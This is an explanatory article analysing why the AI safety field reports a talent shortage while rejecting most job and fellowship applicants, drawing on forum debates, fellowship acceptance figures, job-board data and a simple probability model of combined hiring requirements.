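# Why AI safety has a talent shortage and a surplus of rejected applicants at the same time

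## What the shortage and the surplus are

AI safety is the work of reducing serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people using AI systems to build weapons, or humans losing control of the systems. Company teams, non-profits, government institutes and funders employ people to do this work, and many of these employers say they cannot find the staff they need. Yet they reject most applicants, both for jobs and for fellowships, which are temporary, usually paid programmes in which a newcomer works under a mentor. Many of the employers and applicants come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to help others most and then do it. Much of the argument about hiring has taken place on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum.

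In February 2026 an applicant there asked why organisations with money to spend did not create more jobs. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a job board, tells its readers that the world's most pressing problems need more people, yet the applicant saw each new opening on that board draw what looked like hundreds of candidates with excellent credentials. The manager of the job board gave two reasons. Applicants with great credentials often do not fit the job, which tends to require particular skills and a lot of "context", the employers' word for knowledge of the arguments about AI risk, the field's organisations and how they work. The organisations working on a problem can also lack the managers to absorb more people, even when the problem needs them.

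The applicant disagreed, and argued that an employer with 300 good candidates picks the one who can deliver soonest with the least supervision, as any employer can when candidates are plentiful. The applicant contrasted this with the technology industry during the pandemic, when demand jumped and firms hired people who did not quite fit and trained them. In the applicant's view, an employer who would rather leave a post empty than train someone is not urgently short of people. The applicant also asked why, if the shortage is of managers, more money does not go into middle management and training.

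The pandemic comparison is imperfect because a technology firm with tens of thousands of staff can absorb more hiring mistakes than an AI safety team, and most of these teams have ten people or fewer. The question about managers is harder to dismiss, since an organisation with money could in principle spend it on building up its management.

### The employers and the size of the field

The best-known company safety teams are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The non-profits include METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works on policy. Some governments have their own institutes, and Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest. University groups also do a good deal of the research. The funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, according to *Talent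 Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring.

Nobody knows exactly how many people work in AI safety. The most detailed public count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's figure for 2022 was 400. The method is rough, an intuitive guess for each organisation based on its team page, LinkedIn presence and output. One reader pointed out that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the current count. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

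Safety staff at companies are particularly hard to count. The 2025 analysis counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. For a March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to search public profiles. It found 119 people working on safety at Anthropic and 373 across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The count even included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, but Anthropic still objected that 119 was much too low.

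The number of people working in AI safety also depends on what counts as AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives "probably around 1,000" for alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to pursue the intended aims and containing them if they do not. Zershaaneh Qureshi, in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published in February 2026, estimates a few thousand for all the most important challenges from AI. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone, which is hard to reconcile with the guide's 1,000. The May 2026 review of hiring evidence found no reliable headcount for this year, so one thousand to a few thousand is about as precise as an estimate can be.

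Even that loose range helps explain how a shortage and a surplus can coexist. Fifty empty senior posts would be a serious shortage in a field this small, but filling them would hardly reduce the number of applicants, since a single popular fellowship can draw thousands.

### Short of people, or short of money

The standard terms "talent-constrained" and "funding-constrained" come from the EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism*, which explains them with two imaginary organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year but has found nobody suitable after a year of recruiting, so it is talent-constrained. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which only just covers its present costs. Several suitable people have offered to work for it, but it cannot afford to hire them, so it is funding-constrained. Most real organisations are between the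 two.

Organisation A decides who counts as "suitable", so whether it is talent-constrained depends partly on its hiring bar, the lowest expected quality it would accept rather than leave the post empty. Lowering the bar far enough would remove the constraint, but might make the organisation worse. Pay matters too. The EA Forum page cites Vipul Naik's 2014 argument that organisations calling themselves talent-constrained might simply not be paying enough, although there are also considerations against this view.

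Organisation A does not look short of anything from outside, because after a year of recruiting it has rejected many people, and each has reason to think it had plenty of choice. There could also be an Organisation C, which has the money and knows good candidates but has nobody free to manage them. Neither of the two standard labels fits Organisation C, and the job-board manager's point about capacity amounted to saying that many employers are in this position.

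### How the claim developed

In November 2015 Todd published an article for 80,000 Hours called *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. The organisation later surveyed leaders of EA organisations about the skills they most needed and how they would trade staff against donations. In October 2018, within days of the latest survey, it had to publish a piece on why leaders put such high financial values on their recent hires and why, if those values were right, they were not hiring faster. A month later it published an article on nine misconceptions about "talent gaps".

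By then some readers had believed the message and applied for jobs. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) is a pseudonymous account of 20 applications in twelve months, none of which led to an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among roughly 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The jobs were in research, grant-making, operations and movement-building, several of them at organisations concerned with AI. The applicant listed 298 hours spent on the applications, which is between seven and eight weeks of full-time work. Much of that time went into work tests, which are short tasks that imitate the job. Employers paid for some of the time in 4 of the 20 cases. To the applicant, the message of the whole experience seemed to be "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people."

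This is one person's record, and the applicant acknowledged that someone with work experience outside research and hospitals might have done better. The applicant withdrew from three of the 20 applications, and one organisation decided not to hire anyone. But the applicant also seems to have reached the last stage for five of the posts, including a two-day trial for one and an in-person trial for another, so they were not obviously unsuitable. The applicant knew several others, in the top 5% of their postgraduate courses, who had each made at least five applications and failed every time.

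Another job-seeker replied that in 2018 they had spent at least 101 hours on specific applications, been rejected by Open Philanthropy, and received an offer from the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That programme had rejected the first applicant after two work tests and 50 hours of effort. Two cases are too few to judge whether the programme chose well, but the two applicants had rather similar ambitions and came away with opposite impressions of how open the field was.

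By late 2020 Todd had narrowed the claim, arguing that the main bottleneck was "specific skills and capacity", including the management needed to train people, rather than talent in general or money. The complaint continued in Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), which reported about 25 applications since January of that year, each against hundreds of rivals, and asked whether months of searching and testing were worthwhile when a shortlist of known candidates might be enough. In 2026 Qureshi's article for 80,000 Hours still held that not nearly enough people were working on the risks from AI.

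### How both can be true

The shortage consists of posts that organisations cannot fill, and the surplus consists of capable people rejected for other posts. Suppose an organisation advertises for a junior researcher and a head of operations. Three hundred people apply for the research job, and twenty of them would do it well. Sixty apply to run operations, but none of them could do it. The organisation hires one researcher, leaves the operations post empty and rejects nineteen people who would have done good research. The organisation can then truthfully say that it cannot find staff, even though the nineteen are also right that it turned good people away.

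The example assumes that none of the nineteen could do the operations job. If three months of training would make one of them a decent head of operations, then the organisation has a shortage partly because it prefers not to train, and the applicant's pandemic argument regains some of its strength. The explanation for the shortage therefore depends largely on how long it takes to train a promising applicant for the job, and on who would do the training.

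Rejection rates can also make the surplus look bigger than it is. If 100 people all apply for the same 20 posts, each post has a 99% rejection rate, but 20% of the applicants get a job.

The word "need" can also mislead applicants. A staff member at 80,000 Hours told Ball that even if the movement is not talent-constrained, the problems it works on are. This is coherent, because the world might be much safer with ten times as many people working on AI risk even if no employer has the budget or the managers to take them on. But an applicant who hears that more people are needed will reasonably assume there are vacancies.

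Direct evidence that both conditions hold at once is thin. The same discussion produced one set of numbers, from a recruiter in animal advocacy, another cause with close ties to EA. Of about 3,000 jobs that the recruiter's organisation published from 2021 to 2024, it classed some 380 as high-impact. Employers had to advertise 18% of those again, against 2.5% of the rest, so some were failing to fill posts in a market full of frustrated applicants. The gap probably overstates the case, because the definition of "high-impact" included posts that called for scarce skills, which one would expect to be hard to fill. For AI safety, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a similar pattern from anecdotal evidence: hundreds of people apply for a generalist post, in operations, management, programme or communications work, and almost none meet the employer's expectations.

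None of this settles why the shortage and the surplus persist together. People have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right, for different jobs or even for the same one.

- Applicants may be the wrong people for the vacancies, in which case the empty posts should cluster in a few kinds of work, and junior research posts that stood empty for months would count against the idea.
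- Employers may set the hiring bar so high that they prefer an empty post to a competent hire, which would show in searches that end without an appointment despite candidates the employer admits could do the job, and would look doubtful if employers nearly always took the best person available.
- Vetting, meaning everything an employer or funder does to find out whether someone is good enough, may have low predictive validity (the correlation between selection scores and later performance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), and if so similar employers should often disagree about the same person, whereas steady agreement between them would weaken the case.
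- Small teams may fear a false positive, an unsuitable hire, so much more than a false negative, the rejection of someone who would have done well, that they turn down every doubtful case, and they should then take more chances when someone else bears the cost of a trial; if they do not, the fear explains little.
- Experienced people may have no time to supervise newcomers, which predicts that organisations hire more once they gain a manager or mentor, and fails if they gain one and still do not hire.
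- Mass applications may bury good candidates, so that their chances fall as the pile grows, but if reviewers can clear out the hopeless cases in seconds and the same people get through, the size of the pile does little harm.
- Money may be available to the field without reaching payrolls, in which case good projects should be waiting for grants while funders have budgets left to spend, and organisations that sit on ample cash and still do not hire would point to some other cause.
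- Employers may hire through acquaintances, in a few cities, from among people who have the right to work there, so equally able outsiders should do worse, and open rounds that ignored location and connections but chose much the same people would tell against it.

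## How many people apply and how many are accepted

Few AI safety employers publish how many people apply. Most known figures come from staff answering questions on discussion sites, recruitment announcements, or applicants who wrote up what they had seen or heard. Fellowships have released more figures than employers. The best documented is MATS, a large 10-to-12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London.

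### MATS

When MATS first took open applications, in summer 2022, it accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of those who filled in the first form, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS reports 98 fellows for that summer. If the acceptance rates are based on that number, around 2,300 people started an application and 1,400 finished one. The other 900 either gave up or were rejected at an early stage, and the difference matters because those who gave up were not turned down by MATS.

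For summer 2026 MATS planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, but its programme page has no applicant count. The website *MATS fellow selection* (2026) gives many more figures, which it says draw on five cohorts of application data. It reads like an internal review meant to help MATS design its autumn round, but it is unsigned, its publisher is unknown, and it is not on MATS's own site, so its figures are unconfirmed.

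The program's page *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. Automated scoring then cut these to 804, who applied to particular mentors. The mentors took 519 of them further, usually with a work test or an interview, and put 189 on their ranked lists. Of these, 126 received offers, or 5.7% of the original applicants, and 63 went on a waiting list. If these figures are right, automated scoring eliminated about 60% of the people who passed the first screen before they could apply to a mentor. The chance of an offer also varied by subject, from 6.4% for empirical research to 2.2% for computing infrastructure, though many people applied in more than one.

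Some of this agrees with what MATS has made public. The site's page *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) lists 1,454 completed applications for what should be the summer 2025 cohort, judging by its number. With 98 fellows, that gives 6.7%, close to the 7% in MATS's own account, and 126 offers would be consistent with a planned cohort of 120. Other parts are inconsistent. A third page, *Stream–applicant matching*, lists 1,059 people at the last stage, while the first page lists 804. The education shares for summer 2026 total only 75%, and the commentary describes a growing share of applicants with bachelor's degrees, but the table below it shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The raw counts may well be genuine, but the interpretation needs checking line by line.

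The MATS applicant pool may hardly have changed between summer 2025 and summer 2026, although the site says it has grown. The site's counts of completed applications are 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and then 2,210 for summer 2026. But the last figure seems to include everyone who sent in the first form, while the summer 2025 figure seems to include only those who finished. About 2,300 people sent in the first form in summer 2025. If so, the 5.7% should be compared with the earlier 4.3%, not the 7%, and MATS has become slightly easier to get into. Even this comparison slightly overstates the change, because the 5.7% counts offers. The site lists 108 acceptances, which is 4.9% of applicants.

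### Other fellowships

Pivotal (2026), which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. Its staff have also used an estimate of 3.5%. At 3%, a cohort of about 25 implies a little over 800 applicants.

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying to seven fellowships and gives acceptance rates for three of them without citing sources: about 18% for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, 8% for the MATS round that followed, and 1% for a programme called ERA. The MATS figure is believable because it is close to MATS's 7% for the previous summer. The ERA figure has no similar support, and yeedrag gives it only from memory.

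SPAR's acceptance rate is so much higher partly because the programme is online, part-time and unpaid, so it can expand without finding desks or stipends. One batch in 2025 had about 300 participants, roughly three times as many as MATS. If the 18% refers to the same batch, SPAR had about 1,700 applicants, not far from the number who apply to MATS. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) placed SPAR and ERA at the same level, and a reader objected that part-time unpaid programmes, competitive full-time ones and the few most selective fellowships should not be grouped together. The same objection applies to averaging their acceptance rates.

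*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the broadest estimates: acceptance rates below 3% at many research fellowships, and 2,000 to 2,500 fellows finishing such programmes in 2026. Both figures rest on the author's own research, which the author promised to publish but does not seem to have published yet. They are also hard to reconcile, because if every programme accepted 3% of applicants, that many fellows would require between 67,000 and 83,000 applications in one year. It seems more likely that less selective programmes like SPAR supply a large share of the fellows, and that the rates below 3% belong to smaller programmes.

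2,000 fellows a year is a lot compared with a workforce that the most detailed count put at about 1,100 in 2025. The number of different people is lower, because some do more than one fellowship. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. For example, yeedrag took part in SPAR in autumn 2025 and then accepted a place on Astra, a paid fellowship in Berkeley, so would count twice in such a total.

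### Places left empty

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The same is true of at least a few of the 15 to 20 programmes in policy and governance, most of which had plenty of applicants. If a fellowship rejects 97% of its applicants and still has empty places, a lack of capacity can't explain all those rejections.

One explanation is that these programmes accept only applicants who meet a fixed standard, even if that leaves places empty. Someone who has rated hundreds of candidates for ML4Good, which runs short training courses, gave the example of a course with room for 25. If 100 people apply and only 15 meet the standard, the course runs with 15. A high rejection rate at such a programme is therefore poor evidence that it has more good applicants than places.

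It is unclear whether the standard is set at the right level. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the empty places in governance are a possible sign that few applicants meet the basic requirements, but also that programmes may be losing promising people who could meet the bar. Places may also stay empty because successful applicants drop out late, cannot get a visa, or take a better offer after everyone else has made other plans. The data needed to tell how many places stayed empty, and how many for each reason, are unpublished.

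### Jobs

Figures for jobs are scarcer, and nearly all come from the discussion of Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*. A staff member who had run five hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours said they drew 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants. If each round filled one post, it accepted about 1% of applicants. The same person thought a recent round to hire an adviser had drawn the most applicants of any at the organisation, around 500, but wasn't certain.

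Most of the roughly 25 jobs Ball had applied for drew 300 to 400 applicants, including jobs at small and newly founded organisations, and one at Open Philanthropy drew more than 1,200. Another participant assured Ball that over 800 of those applications would have been nonsense or very low-effort, many of them from automated form-filling, but offered no evidence for the number. Even if it is right, Open Philanthropy may have had as many as 400 serious candidates, far more than applied in any of the five 80,000 Hours rounds.

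The table puts fellowships before jobs, and within each group puts the organisations' own figures before those from other people.

| Organisation | Role or programme | Date | Applicants | Accepted | Rate | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Research fellowship | Summer 2022 | Not given | Not given | 33% | MATS staff |
| MATS | Research fellowship, all who sent the first form | Summer 2025 | About 2,300 (worked out from the rate) | 98 | 4.3% | MATS staff |
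| MATS | Research fellowship, those who finished every stage | Summer 2025 | About 1,400 (worked out from the rate) | 98 | About 7% | MATS staff |
| Pivotal | Research fellowship | 2026 | Not given | About 25 per cohort | Around 3% | Pivotal |
| MATS | Research fellowship | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% | *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (publisher unknown) |
| MATS | Research fellowship | Winter 2026 | Not given | Not given | 8% | yeedrag, an applicant, from hearsay |
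| SPAR | Part-time online fellowship | Autumn 2025 | Not given | Not given | About 18% | yeedrag, no source given |
| ERA | Research fellowship | Winter 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 1% | yeedrag, from memory |
| 80,000 Hours | Five hiring rounds | By 2025 | 110, 91, 137, 112, 107 | Not given | Not given | The staff member who ran them |
| 80,000 Hours | Adviser | By 2025 | Perhaps 500 | Not given | Not given | The same staff member, unsure |
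| Open Philanthropy | One job | 2025 | Over 1,200 | Not given | Not given | Ball, an applicant |
| Various EA employers | Most of about 25 jobs | 2025 | 300 to 400 each | Not given | Not given | Ball, an applicant |

### Whether it is getting harder

Pivotal's staff estimated that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had probably stayed about the same for the previous two years, because places had grown along with interest. Pivotal itself went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The staff were replying to an applicant who had the common impression that fellowships become more competitive every year. They said the best applicants had probably become more exceptional, but the last person admitted was about as good as before. They described their answer as a rough guess.

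The number of places has grown. Over 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and MATS (2026) has moved to three cohorts a year. The fall in MATS's acceptance rate from 33% to 4.3% is weaker evidence against the guess than it looks, because it began in 2022, when the programme was little known, and much of it could have happened before the two years in question. The unconfirmed figures for summer 2026 would fit a stable or slightly rising rate. On balance, the guess looks reasonable for the larger fellowships, but there is no series of figures to test it for jobs.

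If the acceptance rate stayed the same, the number of rejections would still rise as programmes grew. At a constant 3.5%, a programme that grows from 15 places to 38 goes from rejecting about 410 applications to about 1,050. An applicant who sees more and more people rejected and a programme manager who sees the same rate every year can therefore both be describing the field correctly.

### What an acceptance rate measures

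Acceptance rates are calculated per application, and most job seekers send more than one. Suppose 1,000 people each send 25 applications, spread evenly over 100 jobs. Each job gets 250 applications, so the acceptance rate is 0.4%, but if nobody takes two jobs, 10% of the people are hired. If each person sent only five applications, each job would get 50 and the acceptance rate would be 2%, but still only 10% of the people would be hired.

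If each post draws 350 applicants and the employer picks one at random, a person who applies for 25 posts has about a 7% chance of at least one offer. Someone with five times the average chance of being picked for each post would still have a 70% chance of getting no offers. Ball's long run of rejections is therefore weak evidence about Ball, and about whether employers choose badly, but it does show how many applications a person may have to send.

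Ball and an 80,000 Hours staff member disagreed about how many people apply for each job. The staff member pointed out that the organisation's board listed 715 jobs while only 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists, so the jobs could not all have hundreds of applicants from the movement. If 750 of those people were looking for work and each sent 25 applications, the average would be 26 per job. Ball replied that the hundreds included people from outside the movement, who might have been drawn in by its careers advice. Both can be right, particularly if most applicants choose the best-known openings and very few apply for the others. The staff member suspected that many of the listed jobs got few or no applications from the movement, but had no data because employers run their own hiring rounds.

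The average acceptance rate also doesn't describe any particular applicant's chances. Pivotal worried that a figure like 3% would put good candidates off, so it made a calculator to help them decide whether to apply. The calculator multiplies the chance of success by how much more the fellowship would be worth to the person than their alternative, adds a little for what they would learn from the result, and subtracts the cost of their time. In one invented example, an undergraduate thinks they have a 2% chance of gaining £12,500 in money, experience and social benefit. Their expected gain is £250, and the four hours spent applying cost £80, so applying makes sense. If many people reason this way, the acceptance rate falls further, though applying may still be the right decision for most of them.

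An applicant who had been put off by the low rates answered that the chances are probably very uneven, and more so as the number of applicants grows. In a fellowship with 1,000 applicants and 30 places, 60 strong candidates might each have a 45% chance, which would account for 27 of the places. The other 940 would share the remaining three, with a chance of about 0.3% each. The fellowship would publish an acceptance rate of 3%, although no applicant had a 3% chance. The applicant added that for someone already sending as many applications as they can manage, applying to one program means not applying to another that might be more likely to accept them.

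yeedrag's results look like those of someone in the strong group. Of the seven programmes, SPAR, Astra and ERA made offers, MATS did not, and yeedrag turned down a final interview at another after choosing Astra. So the programme that supposedly took 1% said yes and the one that took 8% said no. All this took about 60 hours, more than a third of them on MATS. The writer of *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* applied to every fellowship that was open and was turned down by several before getting into MATS. In the programmes' statistics that person appears as several rejections and one acceptance, although the search ended in success.

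One person can also receive several offers. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with twelve mentors and offers from five, before the writer went elsewhere. A count of offers by mentor would include five acceptances, although MATS gained no fellow. An acceptance rate can fairly be calculated from either applicants or interviewees, but the results can differ widely. One research fellowship accepted 31 people, who were 5% of its applicants and 39% of the people it interviewed.

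The size of the surplus depends on how good the rejected applicants were, which can't be worked out from these rates. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* separates near misses, who would have done well had there been room, from people who need more training, people who applied for the wrong kind of work, and people who are unlikely to suit the field. Some programmes already treat rejected applicants differently. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to apply as teachers. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs in Washington, invites the best of those it rejects from one programme to a workshop there and covers their expenses, which suggests it thinks some of them are promising. But none of the programmes in the table has published how many near misses it has, so a fellowship that rejects 900 people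 could have turned away 30 good applicants or 300.

The published rates are also an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic's announcement, for instance, gives the number of fellows and how many of them published research, but not how many people applied. An organisation that draws 1,000 applicants has reason to publish the number, whether to promote itself or to warn people, but one that advertised twice and received eleven applications has little reason to mention it. Applicants also write about the famous programmes. The openings most likely to show a shortage are therefore the least likely to appear in a table like this.

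## Which jobs stay unfilled and who applies for them

Acceptance rates do not reveal which posts stay empty, so people have mostly asked the employers.

### What employers say they cannot find

In 2025 Todd and a colleague at 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring, and 38 replied. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), employers had a hard time finding great chiefs of staff (who support an organisation's leader and keep the rest of it running), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with AI context, but the list does not include researchers.

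80,000 Hours published the results in a newsletter for job hunters. It did not say how many leaders it had approached, where they worked, or how many of the 38 named each profile, so the demand for Mandarin could come from three organisations or from twenty. Respondents also said that one to three years of policy experience was plenty. Several thought a short course or fellowship could give someone with one to three years of relevant work, or a lot of talent, enough context for most jobs outside technical research. This makes the shortage harder to explain, because a gap that takes two years to close should not last long in a field with so many applicants. Perhaps the leaders who held these views were not the ones with unfilled jobs.

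BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs introductory courses on AI risk, interviewed more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty is finding people who care about AI risk and can lead work without much guidance. It describes an engineer who can turn vague requirements into a working system, a research lead with publications and a professional network, a communications lead who has managed large budgets, and a policy lead who has worked directly with government. Each description is a composite, so no single employer necessarily wants everything in it. Because few people have years of experience in AI safety, the managers would accept an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere instead.

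BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, and recommends its own free 30-hour course. The diagnosis may be right, but BlueDot has an obvious interest in it. The managers wanted a record of leading projects at least as much as context, and a 30-hour course cannot provide one.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists more kinds of scarce staff, including information security specialists, senior operations staff, people who combine technical with policy knowledge, and research managers, who organise and supervise research without necessarily being great researchers. Grantmakers are also on the list, and only 30 to 60 of them work on AI safety worldwide. Within operations, employers can usually hire for finance or legal work from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already know the field, and they have particular trouble finding a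 head of operations or a chief of staff. An empty post at that level can also hold up other hiring, because the organisation needs someone to run recruitment and payroll before it can take on more researchers.

These accounts largely agree that employers want experienced people who can run things and people who know how government works. MATS Research, after 23 interviews in late 2025, also named direct government experience as the main gap in policy. But the accounts are not independent, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on both BlueDot and MATS. It also warns that much of its evidence comes from a few organisations that publish a lot. It found almost no public information about what policy organisations need, so there is very little evidence behind the agreement on policy.

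### What employers advertise

On 17 June 2026, the website AIS Hiring Snapshot collected 69 openings directly from the recruitment systems of eight AI safety organisations, so the data do not depend on managers' memories or on who answered a survey. Its analysis, *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), classes about four of the jobs (6%) as open to early-career applicants. About 32 (46%) had explicitly senior titles, and the level of the other 33 or so was unclear.

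AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) uses fixed rules to classify jobs by seniority. A job counts as early-career if its title contains a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the advertisement asks for no more than two years' experience. Titles with "senior", "lead", "head" or "manager" count as senior, so a programme manager's job is classed as senior even if a second-year graduate could do it. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four.

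The sample is also lopsided. Three organisations, Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research, supplied 51 of the 69 openings, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026). The Centre for the Governance of AI and Redwood Research are missing because software could not read their job pages. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that its count probably understates how hard it is to get started, since employers fill many senior posts without advertising. But junior posts may also go unadvertised, as when a mentor keeps on a promising fellow, so it is hard to say which way the count errs.

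A larger collection of advertisements seems to show the opposite. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports that AI-related postings on the organization's job board rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024. Most were for junior or mid-career people, and relatively few for senior ones.

Much of the conflict comes from definitions. 80,000 Hours calls a job junior if it suits someone with one to four years of experience, so a job that asks for three years is junior on its board but not early-career in the June count. The median minimum in that count, four years, also falls within 80,000 Hours' junior band. Both sources found few openings for people with no experience, which is probably what matters most to a new graduate.

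The two sets of figures differ on senior jobs. 80,000 Hours suspects that its job board understates demand for senior people, because employers often tell its staff that they would love to hire people with decades of experience but may not advertise for them. The organisation also chooses which jobs to list, and the two sets of figures are more than a year apart.

Neither source can show which jobs are hard to fill, because both count an advertisement that leads to a good hire within two weeks the same as one that never does. Of the 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026, 43% called for research skills, more than for any other skill, yet few employers complain of a shortage of junior researchers. The evidence for a shortage in security is also weaker than it looks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that nearly half the postings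 at AI companies called for security skills and that few programmes teach them, but the companies may be filling those jobs from the ordinary security profession.

### What the training programmes produce

Most AI safety training prepares people for research. In 2025 there were more than 20 full-time fellowships, and apparently only three were for other work. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. By spring 2026 the organisers of a new residency for generalists counted about seven fellowships outside research, which together took around 300 fellows a year. If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish research fellowships this year, the field is training seven or eight researchers for every person it trains for other work. The ratio is approximate, partly because "research" sometimes includes policy research.

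A research fellowship gives a would-be researcher a finished project, a mentor who can vouch for them and some knowledge of the field. People who want to manage programmes have few equivalent ways to prove themselves, and research fellowships are unlikely to admit them. Organisers of university AI safety groups get relevant practice by recruiting people, running courses and arranging events. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that most of them aim to become researchers, because they tend to study computing and technical jobs often pay better. Students who are good at running things therefore have a reason to compete for research places they probably won't get.

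Training operations staff may also be riskier for the host than training researchers, because a beginner who mishandles contracts or payroll can do serious damage, while a fellow's failed research project takes up some of a mentor's time.

More generalist fellowships might help fill junior programme and field-building jobs (field-building means recruiting and training people for AI safety and connecting them with employers). The Generator Residency, a three-month programme that began in Berkeley in summer 2026, is meant for early-career generalists. But three months is too short to prepare a graduate to be a head of operations. If the worst gaps are in senior posts, adding places for beginners will at first mean more generalists looking for junior jobs, much as the research fellowships have produced more junior researchers than the field's research managers can supervise.

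### How 500 applications can contain nobody suitable

Generalist jobs do not lack applicants, so a scarcity of generalist training can't be the whole explanation. Another part may be that employers often want a combination of attributes, which is much rarer than any one of them alone. Their lists include European citizenship with AI context, and technical knowledge with policy knowledge. A policy job may also require living in Washington or Brussels, a particular nationality, a security clearance or a law degree.

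Suppose an organisation wants a programme manager who has managed projects before, has AI context, is allowed to work in the country and would accept the salary. If one applicant in five meets each requirement, and the requirements are independent of one another, then 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or one applicant in 625, meets all four. Among 500 applicants, the organisation can expect an average of 0.8 suitable people.

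Each applicant has a 624/625 chance of falling short, so the chance that all 500 do is (624/625)^500, or about 45%. The chance of exactly one suitable applicant is 36%, and that person may well take another job. The organisation would have two or more suitable applicants to choose from in only about one hiring round in five.

Few requirements are independent in practice. A research fellowship, for example, gives people both research practice and AI context. Suppose one in five of 500 applicants meets the first of four requirements, and each later requirement rules out half of those who remain. Then one in 40 meets all four, and the organisation can expect 12 or 13 suitable people. In the extreme case, the same fifth of the applicants meets every requirement, and the organisation has 100.

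For other pairs of requirements, people who meet one are less likely to meet the other. People usually gain management experience by spending years in large organisations outside AI safety, and context by spending time inside the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the market for senior operations staff as "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means committed to the employer's mission. Suppose 100 of the 500 applicants have the management experience and 100 have the context, but only four have both, instead of the 20 expected if the two were unrelated. With the other two requirements unchanged, the expected number of suitable people falls to 0.16, and the chance of finding none rises to about 85%.

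| Requirements | Applicants | Share who meet all | Expected number suitable | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 500 | 1 in 25 | 20 | Practically zero |
| Three, independent | 500 | 1 in 125 | 4 | 2% |
| Four, independent | 500 | 1 in 625 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Four, independent | 1,000 | 1 in 625 | 1.6 | 20% |
| Four, which tend to go together | 500 | 1 in 40 | 12.5 | Practically zero |
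| Four, two of which rarely go together | 500 | 1 in 3,125 | 0.16 | 85% |

An employer gains much more by dropping a requirement than by attracting more applicants. Doubling the number of applicants would raise the expected number of suitable ones from 0.8 to 1.6, while dropping one of the four independent requirements would raise it to 4. Advertising again helps only if new people apply, because the same 500 would still not meet the requirements.

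The organisers of the generalist residency claim that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings attract hundreds of applications but at most five qualified applicants, and sometimes none. The claim is plausible, since in the table 20 of 500 applicants are suitable for a job with two independent requirements, and only four are suitable for a job with three. But the table relies on an invented figure, that one in five applicants meets each requirement, and it counts every requirement the employer sets, including any that a new hire could learn on the job.

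### Whether the shortage is real

Applicants have good reason to be wary when employers say that good people are hard to find. The claim is easy to make and may bring in more applications. The organisations that collect these statements also have interests, since 80,000 Hours runs a job board and BlueDot, though it sells nothing, wants people to take its courses.

In the discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, Ball told a recruiter from Animal Advocacy Careers, which advertises jobs in animal advocacy, that the organisation was "scarcity-baiting" by publicising a list of scarce skills. Ball and two acquaintances were all looking for work in that cause, and each had at least one of the skills and had worked at EA organisations before. The recruiter replied that employers and applicants could both be right. Having one of the skills is indeed very different from meeting every requirement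 of a post. But Ball's example is still some evidence that employers aren't desperate, because if they were, people with a scarce skill and relevant experience ought to find work fairly easily.

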